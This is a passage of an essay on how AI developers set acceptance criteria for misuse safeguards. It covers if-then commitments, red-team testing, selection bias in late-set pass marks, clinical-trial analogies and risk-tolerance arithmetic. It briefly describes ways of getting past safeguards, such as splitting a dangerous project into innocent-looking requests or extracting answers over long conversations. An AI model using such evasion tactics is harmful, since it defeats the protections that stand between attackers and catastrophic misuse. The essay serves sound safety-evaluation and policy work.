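# Acceptance criteria for AI safeguards: setting them before or after a dangerous capability is found

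## What an acceptance criterion is and when it can be set

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish policies on how they will handle models that could help cause a catastrophe. These policies are commonly called frameworks, though individual companies use names such as responsible scaling policy or preparedness framework. A framework describes capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, for instance in weapons design or breaking into computer networks, at which the company promises stronger safeguards. Safeguards are measures that lower the risk from a capable model, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring accounts for misuse, or guarding its weights, the numerical parameters a thief would need to run a copy. Twelve companies had published frameworks by the end of 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier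 AI Safety Policies* (2025).

An acceptance criterion states what result, on what test, would show that an AI model's safeguards are adequate. Without one, a developer's promise of stronger safeguards doesn't specify how strong they must be. The developer can set the criterion years before any model reaches the dangerous capability threshold, or when a finished model is awaiting release. The timing affects how strongly the criterion supports a claim of safety.

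### The if-then commitment

A framework's core promise is conditional. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) gives the general form. If a model has capability X, mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development until they are. People who disagree about when dangerous capabilities will arrive can still agree on this commitment, which is part of its appeal. Those who expect the capabilities soon can expect safeguards soon, while those who doubt it can expect the commitment to require little beyond some testing. Karnofsky helped develop the idea and discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president, so he writes as an advocate, though he is open about the gaps.

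The idea dates from 2023. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities and was then called ARC Evals, had been consulting with several parties on what it called responsible scaling policies. In *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), METR asked developers to decide on their limits (which observations would show that going further is unsafe), the protections needed to contain the risk, their evaluation procedures, their response if protections fell behind, and how outsiders could hold them to these commitments. Anthropic published the first such policy on 19 September 2023. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic highlighted its commitment to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its models' capabilities exceeded its ability to follow the matching safety procedures.

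A month later, the UK Government published *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023), a menu of practices drawn up before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. *Responsible Scaling*, an analysis by the policy institute IAPS, called its list the most detailed guidance then available from an authoritative source. The government document recommends that developers tie thresholds to specific, testable observations, so that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed one. Developers should also commit in advance to mitigations for each threshold, then reassess the residual risk, which is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. The document is less strict about how much residual risk would be tolerable. Risk acceptance criteria "may be used", in numbers or in words, and the only example given is risk reduced to a level "as low as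 reasonably practicable".

The term "if-then commitments" came into use in 2024, when Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others recommended such commitments in a policy paper in *Science*, according to the LessWrong post *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*. That May, sixteen companies signed commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated", and to proceed only if they themselves assessed that residual risk would stay below those thresholds. Most of the frameworks followed from these commitments. Laws in California, New York and the European Union have since built on the frameworks, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

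### From threshold to release

OpenAI's framework, for example, describes a threshold for models that might help a novice make a biological weapon. The model must give "meaningful counterfactual assistance", compared with the tools available in 2021, to anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and the assistance must enable that person to create a known biological or chemical threat. This description specifies the actor, the baseline and the outcome, though "meaningful" is imprecise.

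Next the developer has to find out whether its model has the dangerous capability. The ideal experiment, as Karnofsky describes it, would give the model to determined people with no expertise, ask them to produce and release a weapon, and compare them with a group that had no model. Nobody can run that experiment, so developers use laboratory tasks with harmless substitutes or, far more often, question sets that are much easier than producing and releasing a weapon. A model that does badly on the easy test is probably safe, but one that does well may or may not be dangerous, so developers often conclude only that they cannot rule the capability out. A capability finding is the conclusion either that the model has the capability or that the developer cannot rule it out. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies reached this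 point in 2025 and released their models with additional safeguards.

Finding the dangerous capability triggers the "then" half of the if-then commitment. In Karnofsky's version, the developer may deploy the model only where a determined actor would reliably fail to get the dangerous advice out of it, and may store the weights only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. To check the first condition, the developer runs an acceptance test. The usual test is red-teaming, in which people or other models try to defeat the safeguards. The team certifies the safeguards only if it fails to break them, and the developer then decides whether to release the model.

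A criterion that requires red-teamers to fail to break the safeguards is incomplete unless it also specifies how many people try, for how long, how skilled they are, and whether a vague answer from the model counts as a success for the attacker. Bengio and colleagues report that red-teaming results vary with the make-up of the team, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools. The same safeguards could therefore pass a short, easy test and fail a longer, more intensive one.

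### The parts of a full criterion

A criterion that leaves little to argue about afterwards has seven parts. The right-hand column below shows each part for the novice example, using invented figures.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Harm to be prevented | A person with undergraduate biology gets enough help from the public service to make a known pathogen |
| Measure | Share of a fixed set of dangerous tasks on which attackers obtain a usable answer |
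| Pass mark | Below 1 percent |
| Test procedure | Twenty skilled outside attackers spend 40 hours each on the system exactly as the company would release it |
| Evidence required | Full logs, grading by biologists who do not work for the company, a written report from the attackers |
| Who decides | A named officer with no responsibility for the product launch |
| What happens on failure | No release; after repairs, fresh attackers repeat the whole test |

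Each part of the criterion removes some of the leeway the others leave. A pass mark of 1 percent means little without the procedure, because no successes in twenty attempts is much weaker evidence than no successes in two thousand. The measure also has to stand in for the harm, and it may do so badly, since an attacker who fails 99 times in 100 can keep trying. A defensible pass mark has to follow from a risk tolerance (the amount of risk the developer or a regulator has said it will accept), not from the test itself.

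The last two parts, the pass mark and the failure clause, are the easiest to leave out. In OpenAI's framework, leadership makes all final decisions, "including accepting residual risks"; at Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated officer made the final determination under the policy in force in 2025. Someone has to hold that authority, but if there is no pass mark, that person sets one while making the decision, perhaps without writing it down. Without a failure clause, the company can fix whatever weakness the red team found and retest until the safeguards pass.

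*Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before and after release, sets out much of the same material as a five-step procedure. Developers first state what their safeguards must achieve, ideally including the threat actors and assumptions. They then list the safeguards, document evidence that they work, plan regular reassessment, and decide whether the evidence and the plan suffice. Reassessment is a useful addition because a system that resists attack in March may fail against a technique someone invents in June. However, the institute's sample requirement, that safeguards must prevent users from carrying out malicious cyberattacks with the model, contains no number, and a developer could follow the whole procedure without deciding how much is enough until the last step.

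### Weaker forms

Where an acceptance criterion would go, frameworks often contain something weaker, commonly a goal. OpenAI, for example, will not deploy a model that reaches its High threshold until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized", although its framework specifies details such as the novice's education and the baseline year. The goal is to reduce risk, but the framework doesn't define how much reduction is enough, so two honest reviewers could read the same red-team report and disagree on whether the company had met the goal.

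A list of measures is more concrete. A company can promise output filters, account monitoring and refusal training, and an auditor can check that all of them exist. But the auditor can't tell from this whether they work, because a filter that stops a tenth of dangerous requests satisfies the list as well as one that stops nearly all. The standard illustration of an if-then commitment also just lists measures. In Bengio and colleagues' example, if a model can meaningfully assist novices with such weapons, then the developer will implement enhanced security, deployment controls and real-time monitoring.

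The least specific form of acceptance criterion is a named level with no standard written for it. Anthropic's safety levels included one for years, and OpenAI's Critical level is another. Readers can infer from such a level that the company expects to need a stronger standard, but not what that standard would require.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, a nonprofit, scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria borrowed largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored the capability thresholds that trigger action separately from how effective safeguards must be. No company scored above 10 percent on quantitative targets for safeguards against misuse, and none stated a measurable threshold such as "jailbreak success rate must be <1%" (a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to break its own rules).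 Eight of the twelve also scored 10 percent or below on quantitative capability thresholds, but some numbers did exist. OpenAI, for example, defined one threshold for AI self-improvement as a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

The gap between capability thresholds and safeguard standards is narrower than it first looks. Standards for protecting model weights fared better than standards against misuse, because companies could borrow graded security levels from RAND, a research institute. When Stelling and colleagues scored wording alone, OpenAI got 75 percent for its description of what misuse safeguards should achieve, while no company got more than 50 percent for its description of capability thresholds. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) objects that a threshold phrase like "meaningful uplift" identifies the right concern but lacks the numbers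 needed for consistent enforcement. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes company thresholds as ad hoc, thinly justified and hard for third parties to verify. The frameworks are therefore vague about both thresholds and safeguards, but they are least measurable on how a company decides that its safeguards are sufficient.

The *International AI Safety Report* broadly supports this, although Bengio and colleagues do not compare the two halves directly. They find that frameworks typically lack explicit quantitative risk thresholds and define their tiers differently. They also find that recent frameworks have begun to formalise risk acceptance, and that many require a residual risk analysis or a safety case (a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use) once safeguards are in place. However, they know of no established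 mechanism for validating a developer's decision to accept a risk before release. Karnofsky had raised the same problem in 2024, when he listed how to determine whether mitigations are sufficient among the "huge open questions".

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, offers a partial explanation in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). It says capability thresholds became the most common kind because capabilities are easier to measure than risk, for which developers lack historical data and well-understood failure modes. It also argues for setting thresholds in advance, because decisions about safety measures otherwise become "more ad hoc". The same argument applies equally to the pass mark for safeguards, which the forum does not discuss.

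### Three times at which to set the criterion

Suppose the red team in the novice example gets usable answers on 3 percent of the dangerous tasks. The consequences depend on when the developer chose its pass mark.

If the company published the 1 percent mark before any model had reached the threshold, the criterion is early and the safeguards have failed to meet it. The company can hold the model back, improve the safeguards, or change the criterion and explain why. Nobody could have picked the mark to suit this model, because nobody yet knew which model or safeguards it would apply to. An early criterion can still be poor. The company might have set too loose a mark, such as 20 percent, or designed a test that misses the attacks that matter by the time the model exists. Karnofsky warned that many current evaluations and mitigations could look ill-conceived after another year or two of learning.

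Now suppose the developer chooses the threshold after seeing the 3 percent result. It can choose 5 percent, and the safeguards pass. If the result had been 6 percent, it could have chosen 8. The test can then no longer count against release, which was the reason for running it. The 5 percent threshold might still be correct, since a careful analyst could derive it from an estimate of expected harm. But a company that simply set its threshold above its own score would publish the same figure, and an outsider could not tell which method was used. A late criterion set after the results are known is therefore the most suspect kind, whatever the developer's intentions.

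In an intermediate case, the developer sets the criterion after making its capability finding but before testing the safeguards. This is also a late criterion. The score is unknown, so the safeguards can still fail, and the developer knows what the model can do, which anyone writing two years earlier had to guess. But it also knows which safeguards it already has, roughly how they performed on the previous model, and what it stands to lose from each month of delay, so it can choose a test it expects to pass. It may also have little time to build anything better, because the findings of 2025 came out of testing shortly before release, and the Frontier Model Forum points out that risks of this type can take significant resources and lead time to address.

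Engineers attack their own safeguards while building them, so it can be unclear whether a criterion was set before the results were known. It was if the people setting it had not yet seen how substantially the same safeguards performed. Whether a criterion counts as early or late also depends on the model. One that was set late for one model is already in place when the next model reaches the same threshold, though by then the company knows how its old safeguards scored.

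Outsiders can tell when a criterion was set only if the developer dated it. Stelling and colleagues scored published documents and caution that a company's internal practice may be stronger or weaker than what it publishes, so a company may have written a precise pass mark long before it was needed and kept it private. Without a dated record, the release announcement would read the same in all three cases: the company tested its safeguards and judged them sufficient.

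## Why a criterion set late tends to fit the safeguards already available

People who set a criterion late already have a model to release. Suppose the company in the novice example finds the capability in March, after planning to launch in May. By then it has paid for the training, told customers what to expect and watched competitors release their own models. A criterion that its current safeguards fail would delay the launch by months, which nobody could have predicted if they had written the same criterion two years earlier.

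Outsiders can mostly only guess how strong this pressure is. Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that developers have strong reasons to avoid an honest estimate of total risk, because it would discourage investors and invite regulation. The three write for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and expect disaster if anyone builds superintelligence. They infer the pressure from gaps in the frameworks and haven't measured it. They also note that Anthropic's first policy promised to manage the company's finances so that it could afford a pause, and that a later version dropped the promise. A company that has budgeted for a delay can better afford the one a stricter criterion might cause.

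The company also knows its safeguards well, because it built them and used much of the same system on its previous model. Its engineers might know that the filters catch nearly every prompt that unlocks answers to many dangerous questions at once, but that a patient attacker can still extract one answer in a long conversation.

Someone now has to say what "adequate" means, and there are several respectable answers. The company could measure:

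- the share of dangerous tasks on which attackers get a usable answer
- the hours a skilled attacker needs for a first success
- whether any single prompt unlocks the whole set of tasks
- the share of malicious accounts that monitoring closes within a day
- whether novices with the protected model do better at a harmless laboratory task than novices with a search engine.

Experts could defend any of these criteria. A company that had calculated how much protection it needs from a stated risk tolerance would have a reason to prefer one. Without that calculation, it has to settle the choice by debate.

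In that argument, a colleague who proposes the single-prompt measure can give a sound reason for it, since a prompt that works everywhere can spread online in an afternoon. Someone who proposes testing long conversations also has sound reasons, but must add that the safeguards would fail and that nobody knows how to fix them by May. People will look harder for flaws in the second proposal than in the first, and they'll find some, because every measure has flaws. The standard can therefore end up weak even if nobody lies or wants a weak one.

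Psychologists have produced this pattern in hiring experiments. In the three studies in *Constructed Criteria* (Uhlmann and Cohen, 2005), participants matched male and female applicants to stereotypically male and female jobs. They did this by redefining the job's requirements to fit the credentials of the applicant of the favoured sex, not by seeing men and women as having different strengths. The discrimination disappeared when participants committed to hiring criteria before learning an applicant's sex. This is better evidence of cause than a comparison of past cases, because the experimenters controlled when people committed. But a safety team deciding on a product launch is in a very different situation, since its members know more about the subject and have far more to lose.

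Criteria can also drift in engineering organisations, one reasonable-sounding step at a time. Feynman's *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger, described certification criteria of "gradually decreasing strictness". NASA's original rule for the main engines seems to have been that two samples must each run without failure for twice the certified time. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, counts a cracked turbine blade as a failure. But when blades in one of the shuttle's fuel pumps began to crack, the earliest after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, NASA changed the rule to a limit of 1,375 seconds. Anyone who objected that this removed the factor of two was told that one turbine had run for 3,800 seconds without cracks, and that half of this was 1,900. But two other turbines that ran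 at least as long had 17 cracked blades between them. Finally, officials counted only a completely fractured blade as a failure, and by that definition no engine had ever failed.

Feynman accepted that the last step might be justified, since inspectors might catch cracks before they grew dangerous, and the main engines worked perfectly on Challenger's final flight. The rubber seals that failed on that flight had a similar history. They were not designed to erode. When hot gas eroded a seal to a depth of a third of its radius, officials cited an experiment in which a seal had failed only when cut one full radius deep, and claimed a safety factor of three. NASA at least had written rules, so Feynman could trace each departure from them.

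### The selection arithmetic

The effect of choosing a measure late depends on how many measures are available and how closely they agree. Suppose a company's safeguards are inadequate, but each of five imperfect measures has a 20 percent chance of passing them anyway. If the company names one measure in advance, it has a 20 percent chance of a false pass. If it chooses after seeing all five scores, and the measures err independently, the chance that it can find at least one false pass is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67 percent.

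Real measures overlap, because a weak filter does badly on most of them. *Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability* gives a formula for a similar case, in which a researcher measures several outcomes and reports only the significant ones. The chance of at least one success is 1 − P(Z₁ ≤ c, …, Zₖ ≤ c), where the Zs are the scores on k measures and c is the cutoff. For five normally distributed scores, each with a 20 percent chance of passing, the formula gives these results:

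| Correlation between any two measures | Chance that at least one of the five passes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 67% |
| 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.8 | 37% |
| 1 | 20% |

At a correlation of 1, the five measures always give the same result, so being able to choose among them doesn't raise the chance of a pass. The chance can also rise above 67 percent if safeguards that fail one measure are more likely to pass another, as when tuning a filter to catch short prompts makes it miss long conversations. In the extreme case, a safeguard always passes exactly one of the five measures, so the company can always find a pass.

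Letting a company choose the measure also makes a pass less informative. Suppose adequate safeguards would pass each measure 90 percent of the time and inadequate ones 20 percent of the time, and an outsider initially thinks the two are equally likely. A pass on a measure named in advance raises the outsider's probability that the safeguards are adequate to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2), or about 82 percent. If the company can instead choose whichever of five independent measures its safeguards pass, adequate safeguards will almost always pass at least one, but inadequate ones will do so 67 percent of the time, so a pass raises the probability to only about 60 percent. Requiring a pass on all five would nearly eliminate false passes, but adequate safeguards would then fail 41 percent of the time, so a company can have honest reasons for not requiring it.

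A company that hasn't yet run the tests can only predict which measure its safeguards will pass. If its predictions are no better than guesses, the chance of a false pass falls back to 20 percent. That chance rises toward 67 percent the better the company knows its safeguards.

A company can choose more than the measure. Stefan and Schönbrodt (2023), in *Big little lies*, compiled 12 strategies that researchers use to turn a failed test into a successful one, and simulated how each affects the rate of false positives. In red-teaming, a company could stop the test early, exclude an attack as unrealistic, or count a vague answer as a refusal. If it can set the pass mark itself after seeing the score, it can guarantee a pass.

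Equivalence testing in statistics is a close parallel. A researcher tries to show that an effect is too small to matter and must state a margin for "too small", much as a safeguard test aims to show that the remaining harm is small enough. Campbell and Gustafson note in *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?* that too wide a margin makes the conclusion meaningless, while too narrow a margin leaves the test with little chance of success. They also describe the bias from setting the margin afterwards as unclear. The figures above show how such a bias can arise, but not how large it is at any company.

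### Clinical trials

Medical researchers have faced this problem for decades. A 1997 US law required them to register certain clinical trials, and the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000. Registering a trial is a form of pre-registration, which means making a dated record of a test and how it will be judged before the results exist. The key entry for a trial is the primary outcome, the main result by which the researchers will judge the treatment.

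*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for cardiovascular disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 percent) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8 percent) published from 2000 onwards. All of the later trials were registered in advance, and none of the earlier ones were.

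Twelve of the 25 registered trials also showed a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If the investigators could have chosen the primary outcome after seeing the results, between 48 and 56 percent of these trials could have reported success, which is close to the rate for the earlier trials. The range depends on whether those 12 include the 2 trials that succeeded on their registered primary outcome.

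Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the fall, because their sample is small and much else changed around 2000. They think tougher comparisons are an unlikely explanation, since 60 percent of the earlier trials and 64 percent of the later ones compared the treatment with a placebo. But ordinary heart care had improved, so new treatments had less to add. The institute was also directly involved in nearly 80 percent of the later trials, while outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones.

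For AI safeguards, the 12 trials with a benefit on another measure matter more than the fall from 57 to 8 percent. A red-team exercise, like a heart trial, produces many measurements, and the heart trials show how often at least one of many measurements is a success. The size of the fall doesn't apply to safeguards, because heart trials test whether a treatment has any effect compared with a control group. Safeguards nearly always have some effect, and the dispute is about whether it is enough. That question leaves more room for choice, because somebody also has to set the pass mark.

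Researchers can also register a criterion and then depart from it. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015 against their pre-trial protocols or registry entries. The articles correctly reported 76 percent of the primary outcomes. They also contained 365 new outcomes that weren't declared as new, an average of 5.4 per trial. Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials with discrepancies, and the journals published 23 of the letters.

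COMPare counted departures from the plan but didn't test whether they made the treatments look better. Goldacre and colleagues do cite an earlier review of such checks, in which the eight studies that examined this found that switching favoured significant results in half the trials. COMPare also can't show how the same trials would have turned out without registration.

COMPare's lesson about enforcement applies well to AI safeguards. All five journals it studied were listed as endorsing CONSORT, a reporting standard that requires authors to declare changes of outcome, yet they still published trials with undeclared changes. Checking each trial took Goldacre's team one to seven hours. An AI company is in effect both the author and the journal, because it runs the test and decides whether the result is good enough to release the model. Outsiders can make a comparison like COMPare's only if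 the company has published a dated criterion and someone is willing to do the checking.

### Psychology papers

Psychology has a weaker and a stronger way to commit to a research plan. A psychologist who pre-registers a study posts the hypotheses and analysis plan in advance, but a journal may still reject the paper if the result is dull. *The past, present and future of Registered Reports* (Chambers and Tzavella, 2022) describes the stronger way, the registered report, in which reviewers assess the plan before the research begins and the journal commits to publishing the paper whatever the results. After that, reviewers and editors may not reconsider whether the method was right.

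Scheel and colleagues (2021) compared registered reports with a random sample of 152 ordinary psychology papers. The first hypothesis each paper tested was supported in 96 percent of the ordinary papers and 44 percent of the registered reports. Chambers and Tzavella warn against crediting the whole gap to the format. Authors who know that a journal will publish their results whatever they find may test riskier ideas, and the format may attract authors who are already more careful. Journals' preference for positive results also inflates the ordinary figure.

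A comparison from parapsychology, the study of telepathy and similar claims, comes closer to measuring false passes because the true effect there is presumably zero. If so, about 5 percent of tests should reach significance by chance. For 17 years from 1976, one parapsychology journal published registered reports alongside ordinary papers. In *Registered reports*, Wiseman and colleagues found that 28.4 percent of the 232 tests in ordinary papers were significant, compared with 8.4 percent of the 131 tests in registered reports. Here too, researchers who registered may have been more careful in other ways.

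Pre-registration has a weaker record when it comes without a journal's promise to publish. In *Preregistration in practice*, van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023) paired 193 pre-registered psychology studies with 193 similar studies that weren't pre-registered. The share of positive results was practically the same, at 69 percent against 68. The pre-registered studies did have larger samples, with a median of 216 participants against 116, and more often included a calculation of the sample size they needed (55 percent against 23). The comparison is imperfect because van den Akker and colleagues counted only registered hypotheses in the pre-registered studies but almost every reported test in the others, which probably lowered the share of positive results in the others. Even so, the result is evidence against assuming that a written plan is enough to change what people report.

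An AI company that sets its criterion early is more like a psychologist who pre-registers a study than one who submits a registered report. A registered report removes the reward for a positive result, since the journal will publish either way. Nobody can remove a developer's reward for passing an acceptance test, because failing it delays the launch. An early criterion alone therefore can't be expected to produce anything like the gap between 96 and 44 percent. A company could still copy the rest of the registered-report format by having outsiders approve the test before any results exist and refusing to revisit the method afterwards.

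### When a late criterion is stricter

A company may also learn something after finding a dangerous capability that leads it to demand more of its safeguards. People who write a criterion early haven't seen the model and can only guess how attackers will use it. Collman and colleagues say developers should expect outcomes nobody could have listed beforehand, and fault the frameworks for concentrating on threats that are already well understood. Suppose a company wrote its criterion when people used models for short chats, but the finished model can work alone for hours. Attackers might now split a dangerous project into dozens of innocent-looking requests, and safeguards could pass the old test yet offer little protection against this.

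The editors of *Annals of Internal Medicine* raised a similar objection to COMPare, writing that pre-specified outcomes "can be suboptimal or wrong" and that pre-specification is "not an altar at which to worship". Goldacre and colleagues replied that CONSORT allows researchers to change outcomes if they declare the change and give reasons. They had themselves added two outcomes that weren't in COMPare's original protocol, and said so in the paper.

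The objection is a good reason to allow late changes, but it doesn't show that late criteria are usually stricter. Even a stricter test may not cover a safeguard's weak point. The company in the example could test its single-prompt defence on ten times as many tasks but omit long conversations, where it expects the defence to fail. It could then truthfully say that the test was harder than the one it used for its last model.

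To tell whether a company chose a measure because it learned something or because the measure suited its safeguards, an observer would need to see the results on the measures the company considered and rejected. A reader who sees only one pass can't tell whether the company tried one measure or five, and the pass means something quite different in each case. The observer would also need a reason for the choice that doesn't depend on the safeguards' scores, such as a newly demonstrated attack. The company could check its own reasoning by asking experts who don't know the scores to choose a measure, given a description of the threat and the candidates. If they choose the same one, it is much less likely that the company chose it to suit its safeguards.

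The turbine blades show why the reason for changing a criterion matters more than whether the change loosens or tightens it. According to Feynman, the FAA was itself considering a looser rule that would take account of the time between a first crack and a fracture. But it would allow this only after careful analysis with known models, within a known range of experience and with thoroughly tested materials. None of those conditions held for the shuttle's engine, so NASA relaxed its rule without the knowledge of cracks that the FAA would have relied on.

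The most convincing sign that a late criterion reflects learning is that the existing safeguards fail it and the company delays its launch to build better ones. A company fitting the criterion to its safeguards would be unlikely to choose one that delays its own launch.

The company's choice of criterion for its next model is further evidence. Simulations in *Accumulating evidence across studies* (2024) suggest that keeping the same method from study to study protects against false findings, even when researchers were free to choose any method at the start. A measure that suited one model's safeguards by luck will probably suit the next model's less well. Later results will therefore test the original choice if the company keeps its late criterion, but not if it picks a new measure for each model.

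## Working out the required protection from a stated risk tolerance

A company can instead calculate how much protection it needs without considering the safeguards it already has. It starts by stating a risk tolerance, for example that misuse of its model may cause no more than one catastrophe in a thousand years. It then estimates how often catastrophes would happen if it released the model with no safeguards. The safeguards must reduce that rate to the tolerated level. Because the calculation uses no test scores, the result can be a level of protection that the company doesn't yet know how to build.

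Aviation already has limits of this kind. In the US, failures that would stop an aircraft from flying on and landing safely must happen less than once in a billion flight hours. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, written for SaferAI, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) adapt this approach to AI.

### Two indicators and a tolerance

Nobody can observe the yearly risk from a model directly, so Campos and colleagues use two indicators that a company can measure. A key risk indicator is a sign of how dangerous the model is, such as its score on a set of hacking tasks. A key control indicator is a sign of how well the safeguards work, such as the number of requests that get past them each month. To connect both indicators to the tolerance, the company needs a risk model, which sets out the steps from the AI's abilities to harm and estimates how likely each step is.

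Given a risk model, any two of the three quantities determine the third. A tolerance and a level of the risk indicator therefore determine the minimum level of the control indicator, which is the pass mark for the safeguards. In an invented example from Campos and colleagues, a model scores 60 percent on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. The company must then protect the model's weights to the third of RAND's security levels to keep the yearly risk of $500 million in damage below 1 percent. If a company can't reach the required level, it must pause development until it can.

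They want companies to do most of this before the final training run, when they aren't under pressure from a release deadline to compromise. Starting early also helps because AI can gain capabilities sooner than forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey in which most participants expected AI to match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025.

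### The calculation

In its simplest form, the relationship is:

residual risk = unprotected risk × (1 − effectiveness)

Effectiveness is the share of the harm that the safeguards prevent. Setting the residual risk equal to the tolerance and rearranging gives the pass mark:

required effectiveness = 1 − tolerance ÷ unprotected risk

In a hypothetical example, a company estimates that its model would cause 0.02 catastrophes a year without safeguards, or one every 50 years. Its tolerance is 0.001 a year, or one every thousand years. The required effectiveness of the safeguards is therefore 1 − 0.001/0.02, or 95 percent.

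Now suppose the company measures its safeguards at 85 percent and releases the model anyway. The residual risk is 0.02 × 0.15, or 0.003 catastrophes a year, which is three times the risk the company said it would tolerate. If it had promised only "strong" safeguards, it could have called 85 percent strong, and nobody could have shown that its standard had changed.

If the company can't improve its safeguards, it could release a less capable model without loosening its standard. Campos and colleagues observe that few measures exist against the gravest AI risks, so mitigations "often tend to be a given" and developers mainly have to vary capabilities. If the safeguards remove 85 percent of the risk and the tolerance is 0.001 a year, the highest unprotected risk the company can accept is 0.001/0.15, or about 0.0067 a year.

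The company could also keep the more capable model and lower its estimate of the unprotected risk from 0.02 to 0.0067, and the safeguards would then pass. So besides publishing the tolerance, the company has to record its estimate of the unprotected risk and the reasoning behind it. Otherwise it could change the pass mark without changing the tolerance.

### Why a refusal rate is not effectiveness

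Developers often report the share of dangerous requests that a model refuses. This figure can't simply be put into the formula, because it doesn't measure how much harm the refusals prevent. If a filter refuses 99 percent of dangerous requests, an attacker who makes 200 independent attempts still has an 87 percent chance of getting at least one answer. Requests also differ in how much harm they could lead to. If 95 percent of them come from people who could never build a weapon even with the answers, a filter that stopped only those people would have a 95 percent refusal rate and prevent no harm. The refusal rate can also understate protection, since a model that answers many dangerous requests may still prevent most of the harm if it withholds the one step attackers can't work out for themselves.

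*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) uses attackers' time to estimate harm from test results. Red-teamers try to obtain answers to a representative set of dangerous requests, and the developer records how many they obtain over time. A separate test estimates how much time attackers would lose to account bans. Experts then estimate how long real attackers would be willing to keep trying.

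Suppose, to simplify, that an attack is impossible without AI, takes 100 hours with the unprotected model, and takes 300 hours more with safeguards. If 20 percent of would-be attackers would spend 100 hours but only 2 percent would spend 400, the safeguards prevent 90 percent of the attacks. That falls short of the 95 percent in the earlier example, even if the refusal rate is high.

The full model allows for partial success and for attackers who could manage without AI. The yearly risk is

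R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts a year, D is the average damage from a successful one, p(t) is the chance of success after t hours, and f(t) describes how attackers are spread over the hours they will invest. Safeguards lower p(t), because an attacker needs extra hours to reach the same chance of success. The developer works out R for a world without the AI, with the unprotected AI and with the protected AI. Effectiveness is then 1 minus the ratio of the risk the protected AI adds to the risk the unprotected AI would add. Clymer and colleagues built this for a hypothetical developer, and call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

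### Risk models from 2025 and 2026

The hard part is estimating the unprotected risk. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), Murray, Barrett and colleagues multiply four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. They first estimate these without AI. Experts then judge how each would change if an AI model could solve tasks of a given difficulty, and a simulation combines the estimates into a range for the risk. SaferAI applied this method to nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). These risk models estimate how much AI helps attackers, so a company would still need to measure how well its safeguards work to get the residual risk.

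Anterola and colleagues come closest to completing the calculation for a real model. They consider Mythos Preview, a 2026 Anthropic model that completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in 6 of 10 runs. For ransomware attacks on large companies, they assume 50,000 attempts a year without AI, 10 percent more with it, a 60 percent success rate for the extra attempts and $4 million in damage from each success. That comes to $12 billion a year. Adding nine other kinds of attack brings the total to $67.9 billion if anyone can use the model.

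They take their risk tolerance from California law, which treats an AI incident as catastrophic at $1 billion in damage. Dividing $1 billion by $67.9 billion gives 0.015, so safeguards would have to prevent about 98.5 percent of the harm. The comparison is loose because the law's figure is for a single incident, while the $67.9 billion is a year's total made up largely of small crimes such as phishing.

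Anterola and colleagues had no measurements of safeguards to compare with the 98.5 percent, so they assumed that ordinary filters would leave about 58 percent of the harm and that restricting access to vetted customers would leave less than half a percent. On those assumptions, filters would fail by a wide margin and restricted access would pass. Both figures are their guesses, which they offer as targets for an audit. They couldn't produce a figure for biological weapons because there was too little evidence.

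The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts about biological risk. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent. This rose to 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and fell to 0.4 percent if AI companies also had protections against jailbreaks and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. These measures would thus remove 89 percent of the risk that AI adds (0.85 of 0.95 percentage points), but only 68 percent of the total risk. A criterion must therefore state whether its tolerance covers all the risk or only the part AI adds. Both percentages are for the whole hypothetical package, not an AI company's safeguards alone, and DNA screening would also stop attackers who never used AI.

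### How wrong the estimates can be

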